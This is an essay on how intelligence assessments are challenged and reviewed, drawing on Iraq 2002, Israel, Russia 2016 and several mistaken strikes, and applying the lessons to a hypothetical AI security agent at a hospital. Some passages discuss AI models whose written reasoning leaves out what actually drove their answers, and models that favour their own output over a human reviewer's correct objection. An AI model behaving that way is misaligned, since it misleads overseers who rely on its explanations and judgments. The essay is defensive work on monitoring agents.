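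These experiments did not test how well ACH helps people come up with explanations, because participants received the list at the start. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails on a neat problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. That is fair for weighing evidence, but not for coming up with explanations. The centre's worst mistake might be never considering that an alarm could be staged. The experiments also did not test devil's advocacy or red teams.

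RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* describes a small preliminary review in which intelligence publications that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes than those that didn't. But analysts may have chosen the techniques for questions that already had many possible outcomes.

### The case for visible reasoning

Defenders of structured techniques can reply that the techniques have purposes besides accuracy. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that explicit assumptions and documented alternatives let a commander judge how robust an assessment is. Heuer likewise valued the ACH table as an audit trail that shows two analysts where they disagree. If the techniques help readers find mistakes more easily, they may be worth using even when analysts make just as many.

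But the record is not always clear or accurate. RAND found that some publications using the techniques left key assumptions or the logic of the technique unclear. In the experiment by Dhami and colleagues, nine of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table, so anyone relying on those tables would have misunderstood how the analysts decided. In the other group, all 16 analysts whose work the researchers could check were consistent.

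Still, a reviewer can see that a table and a conclusion don't match and ask why, which is harder with a few paragraphs of prose. So the defence holds if somebody compares them. Scoring the conclusions later would also help. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues for bringing structured techniques closer to forecasting methods. Forecasts have the advantage that events can prove them wrong.

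### When a model does the challenging

Heuer designed the table partly because few people can keep several explanations in mind while checking every piece of evidence against each. An AI model can fill in a large table in seconds, so the table's help in keeping track matters less. The model still has to list the right explanations and mark the cells correctly.

*Before the Action* (2026) tests the first of these tasks, which the experiments on analysts left out. It asks 15 models to propose hypotheses for 988 cases, either by answering immediately or with a set of 12 structured techniques, including ACH, that the model can choose from and apply in sequence. The paper checks its benchmark scores partly against human preferences, but people may prefer a hypothesis because it is well written, so agreement does not show that the hypothesis is true.

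McMahon made an early attempt to apply the two standards to AI in 2024. A tool must cite its documents so that an analyst can reproduce the finding, and it must separate facts from descriptions of them. If a surveillance team watches a suspected spy, the tool should report that the driver ran red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street before it calls the driving evasive. The tool must also explain why the evidence, assumptions or analysis made each alternative less convincing than the main judgment. McMahon meant these criteria as the basis for an experiment and reports no results.

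Some of the criteria are easier to satisfy than others. McMahon requires judgments and alternatives to be plausible, which a reader can judge from the text alone, but a model can write a plausible case for a wrong answer. McMahon also wants explanations to correctly reflect how the system produced its output, a principle taken from the US standards institute NIST. A reader can't check this just by reading the explanation.

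A model can also narrow the choice before anyone looks for alternatives. If the agent's message begins "Compromised account: lock or disconnect?", the duty officer will compare two responses to an intrusion and may never ask where the pharmacist is. A devil's advocate who argues against disconnecting still accepts the agent's premise that the account is compromised. McMahon would amend ICD 203 to require analysts to rely on their own judgment, but acknowledges that it may become harder to distinguish that judgment from the tool's suggestions.

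The officer could write down possible explanations before reading the agent's report. If the agent is working alone on a Sunday night, the officer can't do this, so the centre could write a list in advance of explanations that the agent must consider in every case, with employee travel near the top. The report could also include the prompt and show which parts the model wrote, so that investigators can later see whether a mistake began with the question.

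### Mistakes that models share

A second model can challenge the agent's conclusions, but it may catch fewer mistakes than tests suggest if both models are prone to the same errors. Suppose the agent is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and the second model catches 90 per cent of such mistakes in tests. If it does equally well on this agent's mistakes, one error will remain on average. But if five of the 10 have a cause that affects both models, such as a false report that both rely on, the second model will miss all five. If it catches 90 per cent of the others, 5.5 errors will remain on average.

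The centre needs to know how often the two models are wrong about the same case, which it can measure on old cases with known answers. Giving the challenger different information may help even more than using a different model. Even a very good challenger can't find the help-desk note if it sees only the 12 entries that the agent kept. The challenger should start from the original records and give its own answer before it sees the agent's.

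A model may also be a poor judge between its own work and someone else's, because language models tend to favour their own output. At the hospital centre, the model might reject an officer's correct objection and keep its own mistaken analysis. Hiding who wrote each version is worth trying, but it would not help if the model favours the kind of argument it would make.

### Why a good explanation proves little

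Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning is only part of the input from which the model produces its answer, so the answer can depend on something the reasoning never mentions. A clear, careful account can be very reassuring even when it has left such a thing out. People's records can mislead in a similar way, as shown by the nine analysts whose conclusions did not match their tables.

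The centre can test whether the agent's explanations leave out something that influenced its recommendations. For example, it could add a line to an old case saying that another officer has already locked the account. If the agent recommends locking the account much more often with that line than without it, but its explanations mention only the threat report, the explanations have left out a cause. The centre can also remove a reason that the agent gave, but the result is harder to interpret. If the recommendation stays the same, the reason may have played no part, or the remaining evidence may have been enough without it.

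Even an accurate account of the reasoning may do little to show that the answer is right. A persuasive explanation is like the fever in Heuer's analogy if it accompanies wrong answers almost as often as right ones. Suppose the agent writes a convincing explanation in 95 per cent of cases when it is right and 90 per cent when it is wrong. A convincing explanation then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 95/90, or about 1.06. If the officer initially thinks the answer is 70 per cent likely to be right, reading the explanation should raise that to only about 71 per cent.

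On the same figures, a poor explanation is more informative than a good one. It turns up in 5 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, so it halves the odds that the answer is right, lowering the probability from 70 per cent to about 54. Reading the agent's reasoning is therefore a worthwhile way to find faults, but finding none should make the officer only slightly more confident.

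Evidence from outside the model can be much stronger. Suppose the help desk rings the pharmacist on a number already on file, and the pharmacist denies having signed in. If pharmacists would deny it in 95 per cent of intrusions but only 2 per cent of innocent log-ins, the denial multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 47.5 and raises its probability from 70 per cent to about 99 per cent. The call helps because its result depends on who signed in, not on how well the agent argues.

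When nobody answers the phone, the centre can still require the agent to state what it expects to see within the next ten minutes if an intruder has the account, and what it expects if the pharmacist is travelling. Ordinary software would record both predictions and compare them with the hospital's logs. Heuer recommends naming such signs early because they are then harder to explain away. The two predictions would have to differ, since an observation that fits both explanations would not help the centre choose between them.

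## How wrong assessments passed review

In autumn 2002 the American intelligence agencies had red teams, devil's advocates and other established ways to challenge an assessment. They used none of them on the year's most important question, whether Iraq had banned weapons. Inquiries into such failures are some of the best public evidence about how review works, because investigators can read drafts, emails and source reports that normally stay secret. But governments rarely investigate assessments that turned out well, so the evidence comes mostly from failures.

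### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

A national intelligence estimate is the American agencies' most authoritative joint judgment on a subject. In their estimate on Iraq, the agencies judged that the country had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and was developing a drone probably meant to deliver biological agents. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and no active programmes.

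In its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined whether the intelligence supported the prewar judgments, not whether they were true. The committee concluded that most of the main judgments overstated the intelligence or had no support in it, although those on missiles were reasonable.

An estimate normally goes through several reviews. Experts in each agency comment on a draft, then agency representatives meet to argue over it, and anyone who still disagrees can add a dissenting footnote. The draft usually goes next to other intelligence officers and a panel of experts, and finally to the heads of the agencies. This typically takes three to six months. The Iraq estimate took less than three weeks, because senators wanted it before they voted on war. Its managers circulated a draft on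 23 September, held one all-day meeting on 25 September and sent out a second draft the next day. The agency heads approved it on 1 October.

The managers skipped the peer review and the outside panel to save time. One senior official told the committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus". They probably would have agreed with the conclusions, but they could still have asked to see the evidence.

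Haste caused only some of the problems. A State Department analyst who disagreed with the judgment on drones did not join the Air Force's dissent, and blamed the speed of the process. A CIA analyst said the statement that Iraq "has" biological and chemical weapons left out a caveat that was in the body of the text. But most of the analysts said they would have reached the same conclusions with more time, and the Senate committee agreed that extra time would have fixed only minor inaccuracies. By the same reasoning, giving a duty officer ten more minutes with an AI agent's report will help little if the officer only rereads it.

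### What the reviewers saw and missed

The Senate committee found that managers often approved American assessments without looking at the raw intelligence, and that a senior analyst's draft might be edited without anyone checking its substance. Analysts at other agencies could not always see the evidence. The CIA had not told most of them of its doubts about two of the main sources on mobile weapons laboratories, one of whom was Curveball.

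The CIA also kept the best-qualified critics out of its work on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. CIA analysts believed the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. They tested the tubes without inviting the Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts. A CIA analyst told the committee that they were "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". The agencies had argued about the tubes since spring 2001, but George Tenet, the CIA director, said he learned of the dispute only when they were drafting the estimate.

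Some experts did dissent. Air Force intelligence, which had the main responsibility for analysing drones, thought Iraq's were more likely to have other uses, and the committee found that this fitted the evidence better. The Energy Department doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Robert Jervis (2010), a political scientist who had earlier investigated the CIA's failure to foresee Iran's revolution, points out that nobody asked how the department could reject the main evidence and accept the conclusion. He thinks the question might have exposed how weak the case was. The hospital centre could make the same mistake by counting two models as agreeing that an intruder has the pharmacist's account when each rejects the other's reasons.

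The wording grew stronger in the public version after the reviewers had finished. "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of chemical agents became "Baghdad has begun renewed production". The public version also left out the Air Force's dissent on drones. In Britain, an official inquiry under Lord Butler found that the government's public dossier went to the "outer limits" of the intelligence (PBS, 2004). Butler also found that Britain had few primary human sources in Iraq, and that checks after the war threw doubt on a high proportion of them (Fox News, *Raw Data*). A reviewer therefore needs to approve the exact text the decision-maker will read, and to see it again if anyone shortens it.

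### An assumption that nothing could disprove

The Senate committee blamed "group think", by which it meant a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Managers held this presumption as firmly as the analysts they supervised. Collectors were told to find out where the weapons were, on the assumption that they existed. Collectors and analysts tended to assume that sources who denied the weapons existed were lying or ignorant. When searches found little, analysts concluded that Iraq was hiding the weapons well.

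Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that Iraq has the weapons, which is odds of 9 to 1. If a search would find them half the time when they exist, each failed search halves the odds, and three independent failures reduce them to 9 to 8, or about 53 per cent. But if the analyst believes that Iraq can hide everything, a search would fail whether or not the weapons exist, so the figure stays at 90 per cent after any number of searches. Jervis argues that analysts should have treated Iraqi deception as a hypothesis to test, and asked what they would expect to see if Iraq had nothing to hide.

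Nobody in the intelligence agencies seriously proposed that Iraq had given up its weapons. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, wrote in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that failing to reach that conclusion was one thing, but "not even considering it as a possibility is another".

Whether political pressure shaped the estimate is still disputed. The Senate committee found no evidence that it had, but Rovner (2012) blames the flawed estimates on pressure from policymakers and a collapse in their relations with the agencies. Jervis mostly sides with the official inquiries. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had weapons programmes, and American analysts resisted strong pressure to link Iraq to the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is good evidence that analysts could have been wrong about the weapons without pressure,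 though pressure may still have made them sound more certain.

Politics may have mattered more later. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no weapons programmes, yet neither American nor British intelligence reconsidered its estimates before the invasion in March 2003. Jervis (2017) conjectures in *The mother of all post-mortems* that American officers had realised war was coming whatever they wrote and had stopped doing serious work on the question. If he is right, a review can come before an action and still be too late, because everyone involved has already committed to going ahead.

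### How layers hide uncertainty

The Senate committee also found that analysts had built judgments on earlier judgments without carrying the uncertainty forward, a practice it called layering. According to the estimate, Iraq was making chemical weapons again and had stockpiled up to 500 tonnes of agent, much of it within the past year. This conclusion depended largely on a judgment that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in spring 2002. That judgment depended largely on the presence of a particular kind of tanker truck, a "possible indicator" of chemical or biological activity. Jervis notes that Iraq could also have used the trucks around conventional munitions or for routine work. Readers of the estimate could not tell how much of it depended on the trucks.

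Even good judgments become unreliable when enough of them have to be true together. If five independent judgments are each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 per cent. The same sum works for a chain in which each judgment is 80 per cent likely provided the earlier ones are true. The hospital agent might build one like this:

| Judgment | Chance that everything so far is true |
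|---|---|
| The threat report traced the address correctly | 80% |
| The gang still controls the address | 64% |
| The gang, not the pharmacist, signed in | 51% |
| It is preparing an attack, not just selling the password | 41% |
| The attack will start before staff arrive on Monday | 33% |

If the agent reports only its last step, the duty officer reads that an attack before Monday is 80 per cent likely. If the centre's threshold for disconnecting the hospital in such a case is 50 per cent, the officer would disconnect it at 80 per cent but not at 33.

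The calculation may not hold if the judgments are linked in other ways, because they may then tend to be right or wrong together. If five judgments are each 80 per cent likely on their own, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent. The 33 per cent figure is also only the chance that the agent's whole story is right. The chance of an attack is somewhat higher, because another intruder could attack the hospital even if this story is wrong.

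Even a small chance of error at each step can make a long run unreliable. If an agent takes 50 steps and each has a 98 per cent chance of being free of serious error, the chance that all 50 are is about 36 per cent. Agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the real figure may be better, but a reviewer who checks a few steps and finds them sound could easily overestimate the reliability of the whole run.

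The way agents handle long tasks makes it hard to see when a judgment has lost its uncertainty. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it may replace the early part of the run with a summary, usually written by a model. "The gang probably still controls the address (80%)" might become "gang-controlled address". The agent then treats the judgment as a fact, and a reviewer who compares the final report with the agent's notes will find that they agree.

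The managers of the Iraq estimate saved time by copying language from earlier papers. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that "we couldn't argue with what was said", because the analysts had written it themselves in previous publications.

The committee wanted analysts who built on earlier judgments to carry forward the uncertainty in those judgments. It did not object to the practice itself, which is often the only way to connect scattered evidence. Software that stores a judgment's probability can also store a list of what the judgment depends on, so that neither can be left out of a summary. The officer could then open the threat report first, since the other judgments here depend on it.

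### Israel in 1973 and 2023

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose military intelligence had judged war unlikely until almost the last moment. The Agranat Commission, an official Israeli inquiry, traced the error to a theory, which officers called "the concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Intelligence officers saw the armies massing but explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise. A junior officer on the southern front wrote that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but a superior did not pass on the warning. Ministers had little chance of catching the mistake because they relied on military intelligence alone for national assessments.

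The concept assumed that Egypt would wait until it could win. Jervis explains that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted only enough of a war to convince Israel that the status quo could not last and to bring in the United States as a broker. Understanding this would have been difficult but not impossible.

After the war, Israel strengthened intelligence research outside the army. Military intelligence also set up a small unit to argue against prevailing views. The unit still existed on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza and surprised Israel again.

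According to a summary of its own investigations published in February 2025, the Israeli army had believed that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. The army had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault but considered it unrealistic. On the night before Hamas's attack, officers noticed unusual signs, including Hamas members activating Israeli SIM cards, but after consulting one another they decided that an attack was not imminent. In March 2025, the domestic security service, Shin Bet, acknowledged that it had received versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022, but that these had not led it to prepare for such an assault.

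In both cases the important evidence reached people who could have raised the alarm, so wider access would not have been enough. They had a harmless explanation that could account for each new sign. The hospital agent could likewise explain away warning signs by assuming that the pharmacist is travelling. One remedy is for the software to count the warning signs the agent has explained away and send the case to a person when the count gets too high.

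Some of these accounts are more independent than others. The Agranat Commission was separate from the army, though critics thought it too lenient towards ministers. The army and Shin Bet investigated themselves in 2025, and the army did not examine political leaders' decisions. A panel of former senior officers later found some of the army's investigations inadequate.

### The 2016 assessment of Russian interference

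Reviewers sometimes spot a weak judgment and fail to stop it. In December 2016 the CIA, the FBI and the NSA assessed Russia's interference in that year's US presidential election. Their most disputed judgment was that President Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. In 2025 CIA Director John Ratcliffe ordered an internal review of how the agencies had reached that judgment, which the CIA published that year as *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference*.

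According to the review, the assessment was also rushed. The main authors had less than a week to write it and less than two days to agree on it with other agencies. The judgment about Putin's hopes depended heavily on one secret CIA report. John Brennan, then the CIA's director, had tightly restricted access to the report since July, and most of the reviewers first saw it at or just before the only coordination meeting, on 19 December. Shortly before that meeting, Brennan told CIA staff that the agency heads already shared a "strong consensus" on Russia's intent.

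Several people objected anyway. The NSA's analysts thought "high confidence" was too strong for a judgment with so little corroboration. The assessment therefore presented it separately from the better-supported findings, and the NSA gave it only "moderate confidence", while the CIA and FBI kept "high confidence". The two leaders of the CIA centre responsible for Russia wrote to Brennan that the judgment was weakly supported and unnecessary and should be removed, but it stayed in.

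The objectors also failed to keep out the Steele dossier, a set of unverified claims about Trump and Russia compiled by a former British intelligence officer. The CIA's head of analysis warned that using it in any form risked "the credibility of the entire paper". The agency heads put a summary in an annex, with a note that it had played no part in the conclusions. But the main text's list of support for the judgment about Putin referred readers to the annex.

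The CIA's reviewers concluded that the judgment had not merited high confidence and that the authors had left out credible reports suggesting Putin was more ambivalent. They also checked the secret report against the raw intelligence and found that the authors had read it in the most plausible way. They called much of the analytic work robust and the assessment as a whole "defensible".

Ratcliffe described the findings very differently. According to the Japan Times, he accused Obama-era officials of having "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals" but did not mention that the review had backed the overall assessment. In *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, DiResta (2025) accused him of encouraging the rewriting of history. In the Maxwell School's *Taylor Talks to AP About CIA Report Criticizing Investigation of Russia's Support* (2025), the political scientist Brian Taylor says that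 the review does not even address the underlying evidence about Russia, let alone change it.

The review warrants careful reading because Ratcliffe serves the president whose election was at issue and the CIA did not coordinate the text with the other agencies. But the CIA attributes the work to career professionals (CIA, 2025), and their praise for much of the assessment is more credible because it did not suit Ratcliffe's account. The review is better evidence of how the agencies worked than of whether their judgments were true, since a poor process can still produce a true judgment.

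If the person who wants to disconnect the network can overrule a reviewer's objection without anyone else's agreement, the hospital centre can record doubts but cannot reliably act on them.

### The case against easy lessons

Inquiries begin because something went wrong, and investigators find it hard to forget the outcome. Jervis accuses the Senate committee of treating inferences as reasonable mainly when they had proved correct, and asks whether it would have written the same report if Iraq had turned out to have the weapons. The committee's staff had sensibly tried to avoid this by setting aside post-war discoveries until they had analysed the pre-war intelligence, but they already knew that searchers had not found the weapons. When the CIA examined Jervis's own earlier study of its failure in Iran, a reviewer wrote that he and his co-author had not completely overcome hindsight either.

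Studying only failures also makes it hard to tell which faults caused them. Suppose an agency produced 1,000 assessments, of which 50 were wrong, and investigators who study only those 50 find that 40 had a rushed review. If 760 of the 950 correct assessments were also rushed, the share is 80 per cent in both groups, so rushing does not distinguish the failures from the successes. The Iraq inquiries had no comparable set of successes to examine.

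Jervis agrees that the Iraq estimate was too certain and that analysts overlooked the significance of what they had not found, but he does not think better work would have produced the right answer. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, had hidden programmes before and was obstructing inspectors for reasons that seemed bizarre even afterwards. Jervis thinks the most reasonable assessment was that Iraq probably had active programmes, with a clear warning that this judgement rested more on its past behaviour than on direct evidence. Such an assessment might have changed little in Washington, but readers would have known where the case was weak.

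Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, made the broader argument in a 1978 article that intelligence failures are inevitable, because evidence is usually ambiguous and reforms that prevent one kind of mistake tend to encourage another. If analysts warn more readily, they raise more false alarms, and officials learn to ignore the warnings. If they present more competing views, officials can pick the one they like. The role of permanent devil's advocate soon becomes a ritual that colleagues tolerate and disregard. Jervis cites Betts's related point that our ordinary assumptions about how others behave are usually right, so dropping them to catch the rare exception would cause errors in many normal cases.

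This is a strong argument against expecting any reform to end failures, but it doesn't show that every reform's burdens outweigh its benefits. Storing a probability beside each judgment takes little work, unlike sending every log-in to a second team.

The hospital centre can also avoid some of the problems that limit inquiries. It handles many similar cases, so it can review a random sample of its agent's runs, including those that turned out well. It can give reviewers the records as they stood at 2:41 on Sunday morning without telling them who had really signed in. If reviewers criticise the successful runs as often as the failures, they have probably not found the cause of the failures. This method would work for account locks, which are common, but much less well for disconnections, because they are rare and everyone at the centre would remember them.

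### Records for a later inquiry

The investigators' difficulties show which records matter. In the Iraq and Russia cases, investigators had many documents, but some of the most useful material was missing, late or inaccessible.

| What an inquiry needs | Iraq, 2002 | Russia, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence behind the judgment | The agencies gave the Senate committee about 15,000 pages at first and over 30,000 more on request | The CIA's reviewers could check the key report against the raw intelligence |
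| The evidence against it | The agencies supplied it only after a separate request | It was on file, though the authors had not cited it |
| What the decision-maker read | The White House refused to release the president's daily briefs | More than 200 officials received the most highly classified version |
| Objections, and who overruled them | Footnotes recorded the formal dissents, but other doubts stayed in CIA cables | Dated emails recorded the main objections and some of Brennan's replies |
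| Why the process was rushed | Nobody could produce a document setting the 1 October deadline | The CIA held no review at the time because the subject was too politically sensitive |

The Senate committee could not see the daily briefs, so it said it was unable to determine fully whether the agencies' judgments had properly reached policymakers. Jervis thinks the agencies found it hard to supply evidence against the estimate because neither files nor memories are organised around things that people looked for and did not find.

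An AI agent's software can record much of this automatically. The log should include discarded entries, the times of tool requests and all searches, even those that found nothing. The centre would also need to keep everything the model received at each step, including text that a summary later replaced. For each approval, it would need to keep a copy of the screen the duty officer saw and record how long the screen was open and any objection the officer made. If the log showed only a click on "approve", investigators would have to guess whether the officer had seen the help-desk note.

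Investigators who want to run the case again without the threat report will need the same version of the model. If an outside company supplies the model, the contract could require the company to keep old versions available for a set number of years.

Someone outside the team that runs the agent should hold a copy of the records and have the right to release findings. Jervis finished his study of the Iran failure in 1979, but it stayed classified for decades, as Immerman, Betts and colleagues (2023) note in *The Future of Intelligence*, so few people could learn from it. But keeping records also creates a security risk. A complete log of the hospital case would contain staff movements, patient data and a detailed account of what makes the agent raise an alarm, all of which would be useful to a ransomware gang.

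## When an assessment becomes grounds for an act

A hand-off happens when someone takes an assessment as grounds for an act. Historians still argue about how much the Iraq estimate mattered, since many other things also preceded the war. The connection between assessment and act is easier to follow when the act is a single strike on the wrong building or car, because investigators can trace how a mistaken belief led to the strike.

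### How close analysts should be to policy

Sherman Kent set out the classic American view in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). He argued that analysts must be close enough to policymakers and planners to know what they are deciding, or they will answer questions nobody has asked. But analysts who get too close start to share a policy's aims, and then tend to find evidence in its favour. Kent thought being too far away was the greater danger, though people often remember him as a champion of distance. Walter Lippmann had been stricter in *Public Opinion* (1922), which called for separating "the staff which executes from the staff which investigates".

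Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had also worked in intelligence, attacked Kent's book in the journal World Politics the same year. Kendall thought the book treated the future like a tape printed inside a machine, which analysts only had to read out. American policy helps to shape events, so he wanted analysts to tell elected leaders which developments the country could influence. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis for much of the 1980s, also pushed for closer ties between analysts and officials, because analysts who don't know what officials are working on can't help them in time. When Gates sought confirmation as CIA director in 1991, former colleagues accused him of slanting analysis to suit the Reagan administration, which he denied.

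Kendall and Gates made a good case for letting analysts know more about policy, but neither argued that whoever assesses an event should also act on it, as an AI agent may do.

An agent has no career to protect, but its instructions could bias its judgment in a similar way. If managers tell the hospital agent to stop ransomware attacks, that goal becomes part of the text it uses to produce its estimate about the pharmacist. The centre can test whether this matters by giving the same 500 old log-ins to two sets of runs. In the first set, it would tell the agent only to estimate the chance of an intruder. In the second, it would also tell the agent to prevent attacks and give it the power to lock accounts. If the estimates in the second set are consistently higher, the centre has a good reason to keep judging and acting in separate runs.

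### Joining intelligence to operations

American special operations forces deliberately merged intelligence and operations in Iraq, long before modern AI. They call their method F3EAD:

1. **Find** a person or place of interest.
2. **Fix** the target's location at a particular time.
3. **Finish**, by capturing or killing the person.
4. **Exploit** what the raid produced, such as phones, documents and prisoners' answers.
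5. **Analyse** what it reveals about the rest of the network.
6. **Disseminate** the results to everyone who can use them, which starts the next search.

In the targeting cycle used by special operations forces, the act comes halfway through, and much of the analysis comes after it. In a 2008 Joint Force Quarterly article on an early version of the cycle, Michael Flynn and two other officers called exploitation and analysis the main effort, because intelligence from one night's raid could supply the next night's targets.

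General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the task force, recalls in *Team of Teams* (2015) that material from early raids sat in unopened bags until it was useless. He put analysts and operators in the same rooms and let teams act without waiting for headquarters. By the book's count, raids rose from 18 a month in August 2004 to 300 a month two years later. This increase is good evidence that the method was fast, but much weaker evidence that it worked, since the fall in violence from 2007 also followed the arrival of more American troops and a revolt by Sunni tribes against al-Qaeda.

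Critics also question whether the people running such a fast loop can notice their mistakes. On 2 September 2010, an American air strike in Takhar province, Afghanistan, killed ten people travelling with an election campaign. The military said one of them was Muhammad Amin, a Taliban deputy governor. In 2011, Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network concluded that the man identified as Amin was Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had been living openly in Kabul. She also concluded that analysts following phone records had mistaken Amanullah's name for an alias of Amin's. By then another researcher had interviewed Amin, who was alive, but the military stood by its account.

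A raid that takes prisoners has a safeguard that a strike lacks, because a prisoner can show that the soldiers have the wrong man. Locking the pharmacist's account is like a capture, because an innocent pharmacist will soon ring to complain and the centre will learn something from the call. Disconnecting the hospital is more like a strike, because it does much more harm and the centre may never learn whether it was right.

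### Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, presented the American explanation in Beijing that June, and George Tenet, the CIA director, testified to Congress about the bombing in July.

The CIA had meant to destroy the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency and had its correct street address. None of the three available maps showed the building, so an officer estimated its position from the numbering of buildings on a parallel street. Tenet said that this technique might find the general area but was unsuitable for aiming bombs. The building at the estimated position was the embassy, about 300 metres from the arms agency.

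Military reviewers then checked the position against their databases of places that pilots must not bomb. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases still had its old location. Satellite pictures showed no sign that the building was an embassy. Each check seemed to clear the target, but none established that the arms agency was there.

One intelligence officer did doubt it after seeing information that the agency's headquarters was a block away. The officer didn't know that the building was an embassy, but raised the doubt with colleagues and with the military staff in Naples. Nobody took the target off the list. Tenet also acknowledged that some American employees knew where the embassy was. Nobody had consulted them, because nobody was looking for an embassy. China's government never accepted that the strike was an accident.

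### Kabul, 2021

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, expecting another attack, American forces followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile from a drone. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

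Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, presented the findings of an official review that November. Intelligence had warned of a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul, and Ahmadi's car had stopped at a place that the military linked to the plotters. Observers then took ordinary events as further signs of a bomb, such as Ahmadi's colleagues loading containers into the car. The New York Times later found that the containers had held water. Said blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of the law of war. The video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time.

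General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, said that some 60 pieces of intelligence had pointed to an imminent attack. That intelligence may have been accurate about the attack and still have included almost nothing about Ahmadi. The observers had to judge both whether a bomber was coming and whether this driver was the bomber, and they seem to have let strong evidence for the first make up for weak evidence for the second.

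The first review after the strike made the same mistake. Officials said that a second explosion showed the car had been carrying explosives, and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the strike "righteous". Investigators later thought a propane tank was a more likely cause. Said recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to challenge the prevailing interpretation.

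### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during an American attack on a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard facility. Iranian officials reported at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to CNN's *Iranian president will talk about a deadly school strike* (2026). Other Iranian counts are higher.

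On 26 November, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had not yet released its findings. This account therefore relies mainly on anonymous officials and a United Nations inquiry.

The preliminary American finding is that American forces hit the school, probably because of an error in the intelligence behind the target list. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed this finding with a US official and a person familiar with the targeting. The New York Times (2026) reported that the site had once been part of the base. Two people briefed on the inquiry told CNN that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

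Some of the people involved apparently had reason to doubt the data. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Common Dreams retells CNN's reporting, so it adds no confirmation. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

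The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had acted recklessly and that the strike was a war crime (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission also said that the Americans had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site without adequately verifying it. This is compatible with the story about old coordinates, since a false report about a person and an outdated record of a building could each have made the other look more credible. But the public evidence doesn't show how the two were related. President Trump has said that nobody attacked the school on purpose.

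In all three strikes, several checks relied on the same mistaken information:

| Strike | What the checks shared | What could have exposed the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | Databases with the embassy's old location | Employees who knew the embassy, or the officer who doubted the target |
| Kabul | The belief that the driver was a bomber | An independent check on who the driver was |
| Minab | Outdated targeting data | The warnings about its age, by CNN's account |

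If CNN's sources are right, the commanders at Minab in 2026 were warned that their databases were out of date and went ahead anyway, whereas the Belgrade reviewers had no such warning. Better data would have prevented both strikes, but a better warning system might not have prevented the Minab strike unless it also made the warning harder to ignore.

The military has also been slow to learn from Minab. Analysts usually assess the damage from a notable strike in three stages. Cohen reports that they finished the first two within a week but that by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the DIA would review all the relevant intelligence. A US official said an independent investigation had replaced it. Sources told Cohen that Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews, even though commanders still launching strikes could have used them.

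### What is known about AI's part

No public evidence shows that AI chose the school, supplied its coordinates or caused anyone to overlook the warnings, but AI was used throughout the campaign. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* reports that the United States carried out 13,500 strikes and that the Maven Smart System supported almost all of them. Maven is Palantir software that combines satellite, drone and other data to identify possible targets. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said that the Pentagon used Maven to pick out top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

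Maven therefore probably handled the Minab target at some stage, but "supported" could mean several things. The software might have proposed the target, raised its priority or only displayed coordinates that people had entered years earlier. AI's degree of responsibility would differ in each case.

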